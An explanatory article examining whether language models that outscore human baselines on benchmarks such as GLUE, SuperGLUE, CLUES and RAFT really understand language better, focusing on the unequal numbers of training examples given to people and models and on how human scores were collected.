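# Unequal training and claims that language models outscore humans on benchmarks

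## What is claimed when a model is said to beat humans on a language benchmark?

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict words, and people can use it for tasks such as answering questions or sorting messages by topic. Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks have a human baseline, the score that a sample of people got under a stated procedure. Since 2019, models have passed the human baseline on a good number of language benchmarks, and companies and news outlets have reported this as machines understanding language better than people. Critics reply that the models and the people were not tested on equal terms. On many of these benchmarks, the model had been trained on thousands of items with their answers, while the people had seen a few dozen.

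When a model beats humans on a language benchmark, the result is usually called "superhuman". The term is best taken to mean only that the model scored above the human baseline. Whether the model also understands more than people do is a separate question.

### How the two scores come about

A language benchmark is built on a dataset in which each item already has an answer. One item in BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, pairs a short encyclopedia passage about Barq's root beer, which the Coca-Cola Company bottles, with the question whether Barq's is a Pepsi product. The item's gold label, the answer the benchmark counts as correct whether or not every reader would agree, is "no". The makers of a benchmark divide the items into a training set, which they publish with its gold labels, and a test set, whose labels they withhold. BoolQ has 9,427 training items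 and 3,245 test items, plus a development set for trying things out. Benchmark makers often assign items to these sets at random. As Linzen (2020) points out in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, any habit of the people who wrote and labelled the items then turns up in both the training and test sets, and a model that picks up the habit in training will benefit from it on the test.

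Before a model is trained on BoolQ, it is pre-trained on ordinary text without gold labels, for instance by filling in blanks. Given "a new store opened beside the new ___", it has to predict "mall". Linzen estimates that T5, a Google model from 2019, was pre-trained on about 130 billion words, whereas a person can expect to encounter fewer than 100 million before adulthood. The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. To fine-tune a model for BoolQ, an engineer runs it over the 9,427 training questions, usually several times, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its answers closer to the gold labels. After fine-tuning, the model answers the test questions.

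Models can also be tested with less preparation. In a few-shot test, the model gets a handful of labelled examples, such as five BoolQ questions with their answers, placed above the question it has to answer. In a zero-shot test, it gets instructions, such as "answer yes or no from the passage", but no labelled examples. The superhuman scores that started the dispute came from fine-tuned models.

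The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the answer matches the gold label; 90 matches on 100 items make 90%. Accuracy flatters a lazy strategy when one label is much commoner than the rest, so some tasks use macro F1 as well. For a single label, F1 combines precision P (of the items that got this label, how many should have) with recall R (of the items that should have got it, how many did):

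F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the plain average of these values over all the labels. CommitmentBank, a task with three labels, shows why it is useful. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) scored a program that gives every item the most common label. Its accuracy was 48.4%. For that label, recall is 1 and precision is 0.484, so F1 is about 0.65. F1 is zero for the other two labels. The average over the three labels is about 0.217, which matches the program's reported macro F1 of 21.7 on a scale of 100.

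For the human baseline, researchers pay people, often through a crowdwork site, to answer some of the test items after a short introduction to the task. They usually combine several people's answers by majority vote, so if three annotators say "yes" and two say "no", the human answer is "yes". They then score the answers against the same gold labels used for the models. The "human performance" row listed among the models on a leaderboard is therefore often the combined score of a small group.

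### SuperGLUE

The best-known case began with GLUE, a set of nine English tasks from 2018. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, put the human baseline at 87.1. By early July 2019 a model had reached 88.4, and Wang and colleagues responded with SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks chosen to be harder. They wanted tasks that tested understanding of and reasoning about English texts, and that most college-educated English speakers could solve but the systems of the day could not. On the overall score, a plain average over the tasks, people got 89.8 and the best model that Wang and colleagues trained got 71.5.

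Google's T5 closed most of that gap within months, scoring 88.9 by Linzen's account, about a point short of the human baseline. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the baseline with 89.9. An ensemble, which combines the answers of several trained copies, reached 90.3. Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI". In the same announcement it acknowledged, much as critics were arguing, that DeBERTa was nowhere near human-level understanding and that people are extremely good at solving a new task with little or no demonstration of it.

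Two years later people had slid well down both tables. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found them in 8th place on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. The averages hide a lot of variation, though. Here are three of the tasks, with the human score and the best score among the five leading systems:

| Task | What the test-taker does | Measure | People | Best system |
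|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | answers a yes/no question about a passage | accuracy | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| MultiRC | marks each candidate answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false | F1 over all candidate answers | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| WiC | decides whether a word has the same sense in two short texts | accuracy | 80.0 | 77.7 |

The model leads humans by nearly eight points on MultiRC. It has no lead on WiC, although the training set has 6,000 labelled examples. The human score on BoolQ is rough because people answered only 100 of the 3,245 test items.

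These leaderboards are now history. Sam Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's makers, already said in VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* that he saw no reason to expect the benchmark to detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists SuperGLUE among the long-running benchmarks on which the leading systems meet or exceed the human level. Many others have worn out too. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the scores no longer reliably separate the top models. (Saturation and a superhuman score are different things. Models can all be above the human baseline and still be easy to tell apart.)

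Claims of this kind continue to be made, though the leaderboards have fallen out of use. Stanford HAI still charts each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. The best model averaged 80.1 and the people 77.6. El Assadi and colleagues put "superhuman" in quotation marks because many of the clearest differences arose on datasets where the people disagreed among themselves, and on those datasets a model may be fitting quirks of the labels.

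### From a higher score to better understanding

Hardly anyone cares about yes/no questions on root beer for their own sake. The interest lies in the step from the score to an ability, and that step needs more than the score. Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The model's score is higher than the human baseline.
2. The gold labels are right, so that a test-taker who matches more of them has given better answers.
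3. Doing well on the items depends on understanding language.
4. The model and the people came to the test equally prepared to show what they can do. *(This is the premise under dispute.)*
5. Therefore the model understands language better than the people do.

Psychologists who compare very different minds have to include the fourth line, which is easy to omit because people take it for granted in an ordinary exam. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. A chimpanzee may fail to speak English only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried sign language before drawing conclusions about chimpanzees' capacity for language. Chimpanzees did poorly at that too, which made it safer to conclude that their capacity is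 limited. Firestone calls comparisons that allow for such obstacles "species-fair".

Comparisons have to allow for unequal preparation whether the people or the models score higher. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out that a student can pass by cheating, or know the material and fail from nerves. They also describe a case in which the models were at a disadvantage. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at grammatical agreement in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested zero-shot, with no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

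"Preparation" here means training exposure, that is, the labelled examples, instructions and feedback on a task that a person or a model receives before the test. It excludes a model's pre-training and a person's childhood. Those differ enormously, but they prepare each for any task, whereas training exposure teaches what this particular test requires. The distinction is not perfectly clear, since pre-training text may contain items from the test.

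The rival explanation for a superhuman score is that the model saw far more examples of the task. Nangia and Bowman raised this early, about a GLUE task that involves deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Their annotators had seen 20 examples, while the model had seen 364,000, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the gold labels. Linzen writes more generally that models see up to hundreds of thousands of examples produced by the same process as the test, while people have to rely on their general command of the language.

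In its strongest form, the explanation is that a gold label depends partly on what the text means and partly on a labelling convention, the often unwritten rule that the dataset's makers used to settle cases that readers could answer differently. People who understand every text perfectly will still lose points when they have to guess the convention. A model that understands less can gain those points because it has learned the convention from thousands of labelled items. In an invented example, meaning settles 80 of 100 items and convention settles the other 20. The people get 79 of the 80 and, by guessing, half of the 20, for a score of 89. The model gets only 75 of the 80 but 18 of the 20, for a score of 93. The model scores higher only because it knows the dataset's convention, even though it did worse on the items that test understanding.

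CommitmentBank has a convention of about this kind. A speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the test-taker must judge the statement "they should abolish it". The gold label is "false". A careful reader could well object, as Declerck and colleagues do, that not believing a thing is no proof of its opposite, and choose the neutral label. A few labelled examples would clear the matter up. (In this instance it can't have cost people much, as their macro F1 on the task was 95.8. The explanation has to earn its keep dataset by dataset.)

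This account does not require that the model cheated or that it understands nothing. If it is right, the model's lead should shrink or vanish when people and models get the same labelled examples and instructions.

A defender of the original claim can reply that the fine-tuned models of those years could not learn a task by reading a page of instructions, as a person does, so they needed labelled examples. Linzen accepts that any pre-trained model needs some teaching before it can do a new task, but would have it learn from a separate dataset so that it does not also pick up the quirks of the test. The need for teaching justifies some examples, but not obviously hundreds of thousands from the same source as the test items. The defender can add that Wang and colleagues dropped candidate tasks that were too hard for people without extensive training, so a short introduction ought to be enough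 for the remaining ones. It probably is enough for people to do the tasks well, but the superhuman claims depend on the last tenth or so of the items, where an unwritten convention would lower people's scores. The WiC results are harder to reconcile with the rival explanation, because none of the five leading systems outscored people even after training on 6,000 labelled examples.

### Bad items and wrong tests

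Two other complaints about these benchmarks often travel with this one, and they attack different premises.

One objection is that the test items are bad because their gold labels are wrong. Declerck and colleagues found a MultiRC question about what changes the motion of an object, where the candidate answer "Mass of the object" is labeled true and "The object's mass" is labeled false. No fair amount of preparation would help anyone with that. But if the errors follow a pattern, a model can learn it from the training set, so bad labels and unequal exposure both contribute to its advantage over people. The two problems still need different remedies, because correcting every label in BoolQ would leave the model with its 9,427 training items and the people with their short introduction.

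The other complaint is that the test measures the wrong thing. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues call this a problem of construct validity, meaning how well a dataset and its metric represent the ability in the claim. They note that GLUE's makers chose its tasks by informally surveying colleagues and then filtering the results, largely on practical grounds such as licensing, and that the benchmark does not explore pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond the literal content of their words. Equal training would not solve this problem, because even if a person and a model prepared for GLUE in exactly the same way, their scores would measure skill at its nine tasks and not general language understanding.

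## How much preparation did the people and the models each get?

On GLUE, the people who set the human baseline practised each task on 20 labelled examples, while the models trained on between 634 and 393,000. These figures are hard to interpret because the people also got help that the models did not, and both had learned a great deal of English before seeing any GLUE items.

### How researchers collected the human scores

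Nangia and Bowman hired workers through Hybrid, an online platform for paid data labelling, and took them through two phases for each of the nine tasks. In the practice phase, each worker got a page of instructions, a page of frequently asked questions, and 20 items from the development set. After every five items, the worker pressed a "Show" button to see the gold labels, which appeared in red where the worker's answer was wrong. Workers who scored below 65% could not go on to the main task.

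This threshold was easy to pass. A worker guessing at random on a two-label task would get at least 13 of the 20 right about 13% of the time, and the platform could not stop workers from changing an answer after seeing the correct label. Nangia and Bowman knew this and set the threshold only to encourage reasonable effort.

The workers then labelled real test items. They could still read the instructions but could not reveal the correct answers. Most tasks used a random sample of 500 items, but WNLI used 145 because its test set is tiny. Five different workers labelled each item, and the majority label was used as the human answer. On MNLI, which has three labels, about 2% of items ended in a tie, and the human answer was whichever tied label was more common in the development set.

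The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, trying to put each dataset's rule into words. For CoLA, a task about whether sentences are acceptable English, they asked workers to judge whether a native speaker had produced the sentence, and gave "The problem perceives easily" as an example that a native speaker probably hadn't. For the Quora task, they had no access to the material behind the dataset, and the labels were little help. In the sample they print, "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" count as the same question. A question about which European countries offer Indian citizens mostly free university education and one about which countries offer Indian students free education count as different, although in both pairs one question is little more than a narrower version of the other. A careful reader could study twenty pairs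 like these and still not learn the rule.

Wang and colleagues adapted this design for SuperGLUE. They collected human scores for four of the eight tasks and for two extra diagnostic sets. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk practised on up to 30 items and checked the gold label after each. To continue, a worker had to finish at least five items and score at or above the median of everyone who practised, which excluded roughly the weaker half. The rest answered 100 random test items per task, or all 146 for WSC, which involves identifying what a pronoun refers to. Each item again got five votes.

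Some of this practice was good. The BoolQ instructions had four worked examples with a reason for each answer. One explained that badgers and wolverines belong to the same family but aren't the same animal. The practice items for CommitmentBank were an odder choice. They came from data that the benchmark leaves out because the original labellers had disagreed about it, so people practised on less clear-cut items than they met in the test. For the broader of the two diagnostic sets, which has no training data, people practised on a related task.

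### The two counts side by side

A fine-tuned model got the whole training set. The last column of this table shows how far people were ahead of BigBird, the top model when Nangia and Bowman wrote in May 2019. A minus sign means the model was ahead.

| GLUE task | What the test-taker decides | Examples for people | Examples for models | Model examples per human example | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
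| WNLI | whether a sentence follows from another, given what a pronoun refers to | 20 | 634 | 32 | 30.8 |
| RTE | whether one text follows from another | 20 | 2,500 | 125 | 8.5 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences say the same thing | 20 | 3,700 | 185 | −7.4 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 20 | 7,000 | 350 | 3.2 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | 20 | 8,500 | 425 | 1.0 |
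| SST-2 | whether a text is positive or negative | 20 | 67,000 | 3,350 | 2.2 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 20 | 108,000 | 5,400 | −4.6 |
| Quora Question Pairs | whether two questions mean the same | 20 | 364,000 | 18,200 | −9.2 |
| MNLI | whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 20 | 393,000 | 19,650 | 4.1 |

(The leads are in accuracy points, except that CoLA and STS-B use correlations multiplied by 100. The QNLI figure flatters the model, which answered a slightly revised test set. On the same version as the people, Google's BERT, a model from 2018, led by only 1.5.)

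For Quora the ratio is 364,000 / 20, or about 18,000 to 1. A worker who spent ten seconds on each training pair, forty hours a week, would need about six months to finish. For RTE the ratio is 2,500 / 20, or 125 to 1, and the same worker would finish in a day. A researcher could close the gap for RTE with one day's wages, but no human study is going to close it for Quora.

These ratios are too low in one respect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for up to ten passes over each training set, whereas a person saw each practice item once. Their best model also trained on the 393,000 MNLI examples before training on RTE, BoolQ and CommitmentBank. MNLI and RTE are nearly the same task, and training on MNLI first raised the RTE score from 71.6 to 79.0. BigBird likewise trained on all the GLUE sentence-pair tasks at once. If the MNLI examples are counted, the ratio for RTE is nearer 20,000 to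 1 than 125 to 1.

In another respect, these figures overstate the model's advantage. The people had written instructions, and sometimes explanations of the answers, while the model had only items and labels. One explained example may teach as much as many unexplained ones. The 300,000th example also adds less than the tenth, though BERT's scores fell on most tasks when Nangia and Bowman reduced its training set.

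The number of examples alone did not decide who scored higher. The people were four points ahead on MNLI, which has the largest ratio in the table, while the model was seven points ahead on MRPC, which has one of the smallest. The models' two clearest wins, MRPC and Quora, both ask whether two texts say the same thing, and a dataset's makers have to decide how close in meaning the texts must be to count as the same. This fits the idea that extra examples put a model ahead when there is a labelling convention to learn, and help it less when the instructions already convey the rule, though nine tasks give no more than a hint of this.

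SuperGLUE has smaller training sets. The last column compares human performance with the best score among the five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues list.

| SuperGLUE task | Practice items for people | Training items for models | Test items people answered | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank | up to 30 | 250 | 100 of 250 | −2.8 |
| COPA | up to 30 | 400 | 100 of 500 | 0.6 |
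| WSC | up to 30 | 554 | all 146 | 1.4 |
| RTE | 20 | 2,500 | 500 of 3,000 | −2.4 |
| MultiRC | not stated | 5,100 | all 166 | −7.8 |
| WiC | not stated | 6,000 | 300 of 1,400 | 2.3 |
| BoolQ | up to 30 | 9,427 | 100 of 3,245 | −3.4 |
| ReCoRD | not stated | 101,000 | all 10,000 | −4.7 |

(COPA asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and ReCoRD for a name missing from a sentence about a news story. The MultiRC training figure counts candidate answers, and its test figure counts questions.)

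These figures fit the exposure explanation better. The models' three biggest leads are all on tasks with more than 5,000 training items, and people still lead on two of the three tasks with the fewest. WiC is again an exception. CommitmentBank seems to be another, since models lead with only 250 training examples, but a leading system may well have seen more than that by training on MNLI first.

### Other ways in which the comparison was uneven

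Unequal examples are one of several problems with these comparisons. Declerck and colleagues found that people and systems often answered different test items, that pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, that guidelines and details about the workers were often missing, and that researchers combined people's answers inconsistently. These flaws do not all bias the comparisons in the same direction.

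The difference in test items favors neither side. On most tasks, the people answered a random sample of the items that the systems answered, and a random sample is as likely to be easy as hard. But sampling does add noise. The workers got 89 of 100 questions right on BoolQ, which gives a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3 points, so their accuracy on the full test set could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%. The best system's score of 92.4% is within that range, so the superhuman result could be an accident of which hundred questions the workers got. Sampling noise doesn't explain the model's lead on Quora, where 500 items give a standard error of about 1.8 points and the lead was more than five times as large.

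Low pay probably lowers human scores. ReCoRD paid the $3.60 rate, and MultiRC's rate is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor wages explain the gap on ReCoRD and the 18.2% human error on MultiRC. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they had no better-paid group for comparison, and faulty gold labels could account for some of the MultiRC errors. GLUE paid workers about $17 an hour for answering test items but only $7.60 for practising, so they had less reason to take their time while learning the task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, calls for evaluators to give people proper time, tools and incentives, because an artificially low human baseline can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

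Missing guidelines hurt people more than models, since a fine-tuned model reads no guidelines. The WiC annotators, for example, were not dictionary makers and got no list of word senses to work from. Missing documentation favors neither side, but it leaves later readers unable to tell how good the practice was. Documentation has improved less than one might hope. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those said how long people had to answer.

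Combining people's answers by majority vote can raise the human score. If five workers each get 80% of two-way items right and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. Real workers gain less because they get the same hard items wrong. Voting corrects individual slips, but it doesn't correct a shared reading that differs from the one the dataset's makers intended. If a gold label follows a convention that only 40% of readers would guess, the majority of five will match it just 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one reader.

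People were at a disadvantage where researchers did not use a vote. The WiC score of 80 is an average of individual scores between 79 and 82, and a vote would probably have widened the people's lead. The disadvantage was greater in the first version of SQuAD, a benchmark in which the test-taker marks the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question. Its makers took one worker's answer as the human answer and scored it against the other workers' answers, a method that Declerck and colleagues think is likely to underestimate people. They had also advised those workers to answer five questions in two minutes.

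The median cut on SuperGLUE favoured the people, and so did the choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues excluded three candidate tasks because BERT had already beaten their human baseline. One was PAWS-Wiki, a set of tricky paraphrases on which BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. SuperGLUE therefore started with tasks on which people scored higher, which makes the later reversal a little more impressive than it would have been with a neutral selection.

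The systems went through far more selection than the people. A leaderboard's top entry is the best of many attempts by many teams, and each team could submit to SuperGLUE up to six times a month and see its score, while the people had one attempt. Declerck and colleagues note that chess programmers tested their systems against Kasparov, while language researchers often compare theirs with a vague estimate of an ordinary person's performance. They conclude that there is no real evidence of superhuman performance, but concede that, without results from a fair set-up, nobody can claim that people are still better.

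### A lifetime of language against a pre-training corpus

All of these counts start when the task starts. A defender of the models could object that the workers already had decades of English and years of school, and that this is preparation too. A critic would answer that the models had pre-training, on more text than anyone could read. Some researchers include schooling in the human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing adults with at least an upper secondary education and giving them the same instructions and examples as the AI system.

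Estimates of how many words a child takes in usually start from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about that many words. Its organisers, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), use an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. This gives 24 to 84 million words by the age of twelve, which they round up to 100 million. The estimate includes overheard speech. The amount of speech addressed to the child varies by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups, and estimates also depend on the method of counting. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* assumes that a child hears 3,600 words an hour for eight hours a day, which gives over 42 million words between the ages of one and five. That is about 50% more per year than BabyLM's upper estimate of 7 million.

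The GLUE workers were adults, however. In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) estimated adults' exposure to words from recordings in which students spoke about 16,000 words a day. If people hear as many words as they speak, conversation alone exposes them to about 234 million words by age 20 and 700 million by 60. As an upper limit, the researchers calculated that someone who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day from birth would reach 2.1 billion words by 20 and 6.3 billion by 60.

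BERT's pre-training text ran to over 3 billion words. Warstadt and colleagues call that well over a human lifetime's input, which is surely true of anyone who doesn't read non-stop. It is about 13 times what a 20-year-old has encountered in conversation, and T5's 130 billion words are over 500 times that 20-year-old's total. Current models train on far more. The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion tokens (units of text, typically a word or a piece of one), according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is more than 100,000 times the 20-year-old's conversation and about 5,000 times what the non-stop reader would read in a lifetime. The research group Epoch AI finds that language datasets have been growing 3.7-fold a year.

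When BERT beat people on the Quora task, it had read about 13 times as much general text as they had and seen 18,000 times as many labelled Quora pairs. Early critics were objecting to the second, larger gap. With today's models, the gap in general reading is roughly ten thousand times larger than it was for BERT, but many tests now give the model no labelled examples.

No common scale exists for comparing the total preparation of people and models. Even token counts depend on how a model splits words. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose pre-training text comes to 12.5 trillion tokens under its own method, and to more than 15 trillion under any of the alternatives that its developers compared. Counts also depend on whether they include repeated text. OPT-125M, a small model that *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) includes in a comparison, had a corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens and a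 training schedule of 300 billion, so it trained on some text more than once. BabyLM caps the size of the corpus but lets a model train on it any number of times. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* objects that this is a different notion of quantity from a child's input. Warstadt and colleagues reply that people replay some of what they have heard in memory.

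Nobody knows how much people replay the language they hear, but it could be a lot. Zhao, Duan and Cai (2025), in *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models*, argue that a count of words heard misses the language children produce for themselves, as when they see a ball and think of the word "ball", talk to themselves, or rehearse the day in their sleep. They suggest, as an illustration, that 100 million words from outside might work like 300 million. Word counts also leave out that children see what the words refer to and are corrected when they make mistakes.

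Equal word counts don't produce equal ability. In the BabyLM competition's own evaluations, the winning entries, limited to 100 million words, outscored models trained on trillions. Yet *The Limitations of Large Language Models* points out that even the best entries could not produce and understand simple questions, which children manage by the age of two. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. As the transcripts grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar but lagged on word meaning and knowledge of the world, where a child has the advantage of having been present for the events transcribed.

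A matched comparison therefore can't equalise backgrounds, and arguably it shouldn't try, because asking whether a model understands English better than a person means comparing the model, including its pre-training, with the person, including their upbringing. Researchers can still equalise training exposure, as long as pre-training is general, but it has never been entirely general. QNLI takes its text from Wikipedia, which was also in BERT's pre-training data, and Nangia and Bowman suggest this as a possible reason why BERT's QNLI score held up when they reduced the number of labelled examples.

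That distinction has since become harder to make. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the Korean model's developers blended instruction-style examples into the later stages of pre-training to make it more competent at tasks. Outsiders cannot check what DeepSeek's V4 models were trained on, because the company's report names no specific datasets, as the news site The Decoder noted. Those 33 trillion tokens may include thousands of labelled Quora pairs or none at all.

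## What happens when models get as few examples as people?

If a model outscores people because it trained on thousands of labelled examples, it should lose that lead when researchers take most of them away. Three groups tested this between 2019 and 2021, and people outscored the models on most tasks. But in 2022, a model passed the human baseline on a benchmark that gave people and models the same 50 examples per task. Although all of these models are long out of date, the disputed superhuman scores came from models of the same generation, so the experiments test the argument directly.

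### BERT with less training data

Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT again on the GLUE tasks, with at most 5,000, 1,000 and 500 labelled examples. With the full training sets, BERT had beaten their annotators on three of the nine tasks. This is what happened on those three:

| Task | People (20 examples) | BERT, full training set | BERT, 5,000 | BERT, 1,000 | BERT, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, accuracy | 80.8 | 85.4 | – | 78.5 | 74.0 |
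| Quora, accuracy | 80.4 | 89.3 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 75.4 |
| Quora, F1 | 59.5 | 72.1 | 61.0 | 55.8 | 51.2 |
| QNLI, accuracy | 91.2 | 92.7 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 85.7 |

(MRPC has only 3,700 training pairs, so there is no separate result for 5,000.)

With 1,000 examples, BERT scored below the people on all three tasks. Its largest lead had been on Quora, where it beat them by 8.9 points in accuracy and 12.6 in F1 after training on all 364,000 pairs. With 5,000 pairs, it led by 1.8 and 1.5, so about four fifths of the accuracy lead came from the other 359,000. With 1,000 pairs, BERT trailed by 2.6 points in accuracy and 3.7 in F1, and with 500 it trailed by 5.0 and 8.3. BERT needed between 1,000 and 5,000 pairs to match workers who had practised on 20, which is 50 to 250 times as many.

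The human scores on Quora and MRPC have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so people's leads of 2.6 and 2.3 points over BERT with 1,000 examples could be due to chance. Their leads of 5.0 and 6.8 points over BERT with 500 examples are much harder to attribute to chance. Even 500 is 25 times the 20 examples that people saw, and Nangia and Bowman did not test BERT with that few.

Without the workers' instructions, BERT had to learn from labelled examples both what the task was and how the dataset's makers had settled the doubtful cases. Cutting its training data to 500 examples limited both, and left it with not nearly enough to learn the task itself. The drop in its scores therefore doesn't clearly show that it had been using the extra examples to learn labelling conventions. If convention were the only cause, BERT should have lost most on Quora and MRPC, the two paraphrase tasks where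 convention seems to matter most. It lost 14 points on Quora and 11 on MRPC, but 25 on MNLI, where it had never been ahead of people.

Nangia and Bowman kept the training settings that BERT's developers had reported. BERT might have scored higher with 500 examples if they had used a technique designed for small training sets.

### Ten to thirty examples

In *CLUES*, Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues (2021) argued that superhuman benchmark scores are little evidence of broad human-level ability when models get far more task-specific data than people need. They worked at Microsoft, which had announced such a score for DeBERTa on SuperGLUE earlier that year. Their benchmark has six tasks, cut down from existing datasets. People and models got 10, 20 or 30 labelled examples and then took the same test of 200 to 600 items.

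A model's score can depend on which few examples it gets, so they drew five different training sets of each size and averaged the scores. They also provided no validation set, the separate labelled examples that engineers normally use to choose settings or pick the best of several training runs, because it would have effectively given the models extra examples. When they trained the smaller version of BERT on ten sentiment examples and used another ten to choose the best version of the trained model, its average score rose by 7%.

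Three new workers, paid $12 an hour, did the task for each number of examples. They read a short description of the task, then answered each practice item before seeing the correct answer, and could not change their answers afterward. The human score is the average of the three workers' scores, not a majority vote.

Mukherjee and colleagues scored every task the same way. Each answer is a set of words or phrases copied from the text, such as all the personal names in a sentence. For each item, they computed the F1 between the test-taker's set and the correct set, counting only exact matches, then averaged the scores over all items. If the correct set is empty, an empty answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. For tasks with a single answer, the average F1 equals accuracy.

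These are the results with 20 examples, the number at which workers did best on most tasks:

| Task | What the test-taker does | People | Best model | People's lead | Best model with full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | decides whether a review is positive or negative | 83.0 | 92.0 | −9.0 | 100.0 |
| MNLI | decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 78.6 | 60.7 | 17.9 | 88.1 |
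| WikiANN | picks out names in Wikipedia text | 83.5 | 62.8 | 20.7 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | marks the answer to a question in a passage, if there is one | 76.4 | 44.4 | 32.0 | 90.0 |
| CoNLL03 | picks out names in news text | 89.7 | 51.3 | 38.4 | 93.6 |
| ReCoRD | fills in a missing name in a sentence about a news story | 94.2 | 16.8 | 77.4 | 80.7 |

(On the two name-finding tasks, the models got 20 examples for each kind of name: people, organisations and places.)

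People were ahead on five of the six tasks with 20 examples. The fully trained models were ahead on five of the six. On MNLI, DeBERTa went from 18 points below the people to nearly 10 above them, on the same 210 test items, when it trained on the whole dataset. This is about as direct a demonstration as one could want that the winner can depend on how many labelled examples the model gets. (Mukherjee and colleagues write that all the fully trained models beat people on every task, but on ReCoRD even the best of them was more than 13 points behind.)

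The direction of the gaps is more reliable than their size. The smaller BERT scored exactly 51.3 on CoNLL03 with 10, 20 and 30 examples, whichever of the five training sets it had. It seems to have labeled every question as containing no names, which is right 51.3% of the time. So a gap of 38 points on this task means that the people could find names and the model had learned nothing.

Scores also depended heavily on how a model used its examples. Mukherjee and colleagues tried three methods. In ordinary fine-tuning, the engineer attaches a new, untrained output layer to the model, and 20 examples are too few to train it. Prompt-based fine-tuning avoids this problem by turning each item into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, such as "The movie was very boring. It was ___", so the model can use a skill it already has from pre-training. The third method put the examples in a prompt for GPT-3, a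 large OpenAI model from 2020, and left the model unchanged. With 20 examples of the sentiment task, RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 52.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 89.0 after prompt-based fine-tuning, six points higher than the people.

The four largest gaps in the table make the models look worse than they should, because Mukherjee and colleagues reported only ordinary fine-tuning on the name-finding and reading tasks, and that method did little better than guessing even on sentiment. Prompt-based fine-tuning was hard to adapt to these tasks, and the texts were too long for GPT-3's prompt. MNLI gives the fairest comparison of the five tasks that people won, because the models could use all three methods, and the best of them still fell well short. GPT-3 scored 33.1, about what guessing among three labels would give. The choice of tasks also favoured people, since a clear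 gap between people and machines was one of the criteria for including a task.

On sentiment, the models may have beaten people partly because of how the people were scored. Taking a majority vote of the three workers' answers could have raised their score from 83% to about 92% at best, level with GPT-3. Nangia and Bowman's workers, who were scored by majority vote, got 97.8 on their own sample of the same dataset.

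### Fifty examples for everyone

Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021), in *RAFT*, came closer to a matched comparison. They collected eleven classification tasks that people wanted done, such as screening papers for a literature review, and supplied 50 labelled examples for each. Some of them worked at Ought, which made the research assistant Elicit, and in their experience users were willing to label about 50 items by hand. They chose the examples at random and gave people and models the same instructions for each task.

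In a qualifying round, crowd workers labelled up to 20 of the 50 examples while looking at the other 30. Those who scored at or above the median accuracy then labelled 100 test items per task and could consult a sheet of all 50 examples. (The literature review task had 200 test items and no qualifying round.) Workers could search the web, and they were told to follow the examples if these seemed to conflict with the instructions. The human answer was the most common of the five labels given to each item.

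GPT-3 got its examples in the prompt, which had room for only 2,048 tokens. For each task, Alex and colleagues chose whether to show GPT-3 5, 10, 25 or 50 examples, and they shortened long texts to fit. For each test item, they picked the labelled examples most similar to it, so any of the 50 could appear in a prompt, though GPT-3 often saw fewer at a time. The people had more help than GPT-3 because of the web searches, the median cut and the vote, but both had the same number of labelled examples to learn from.

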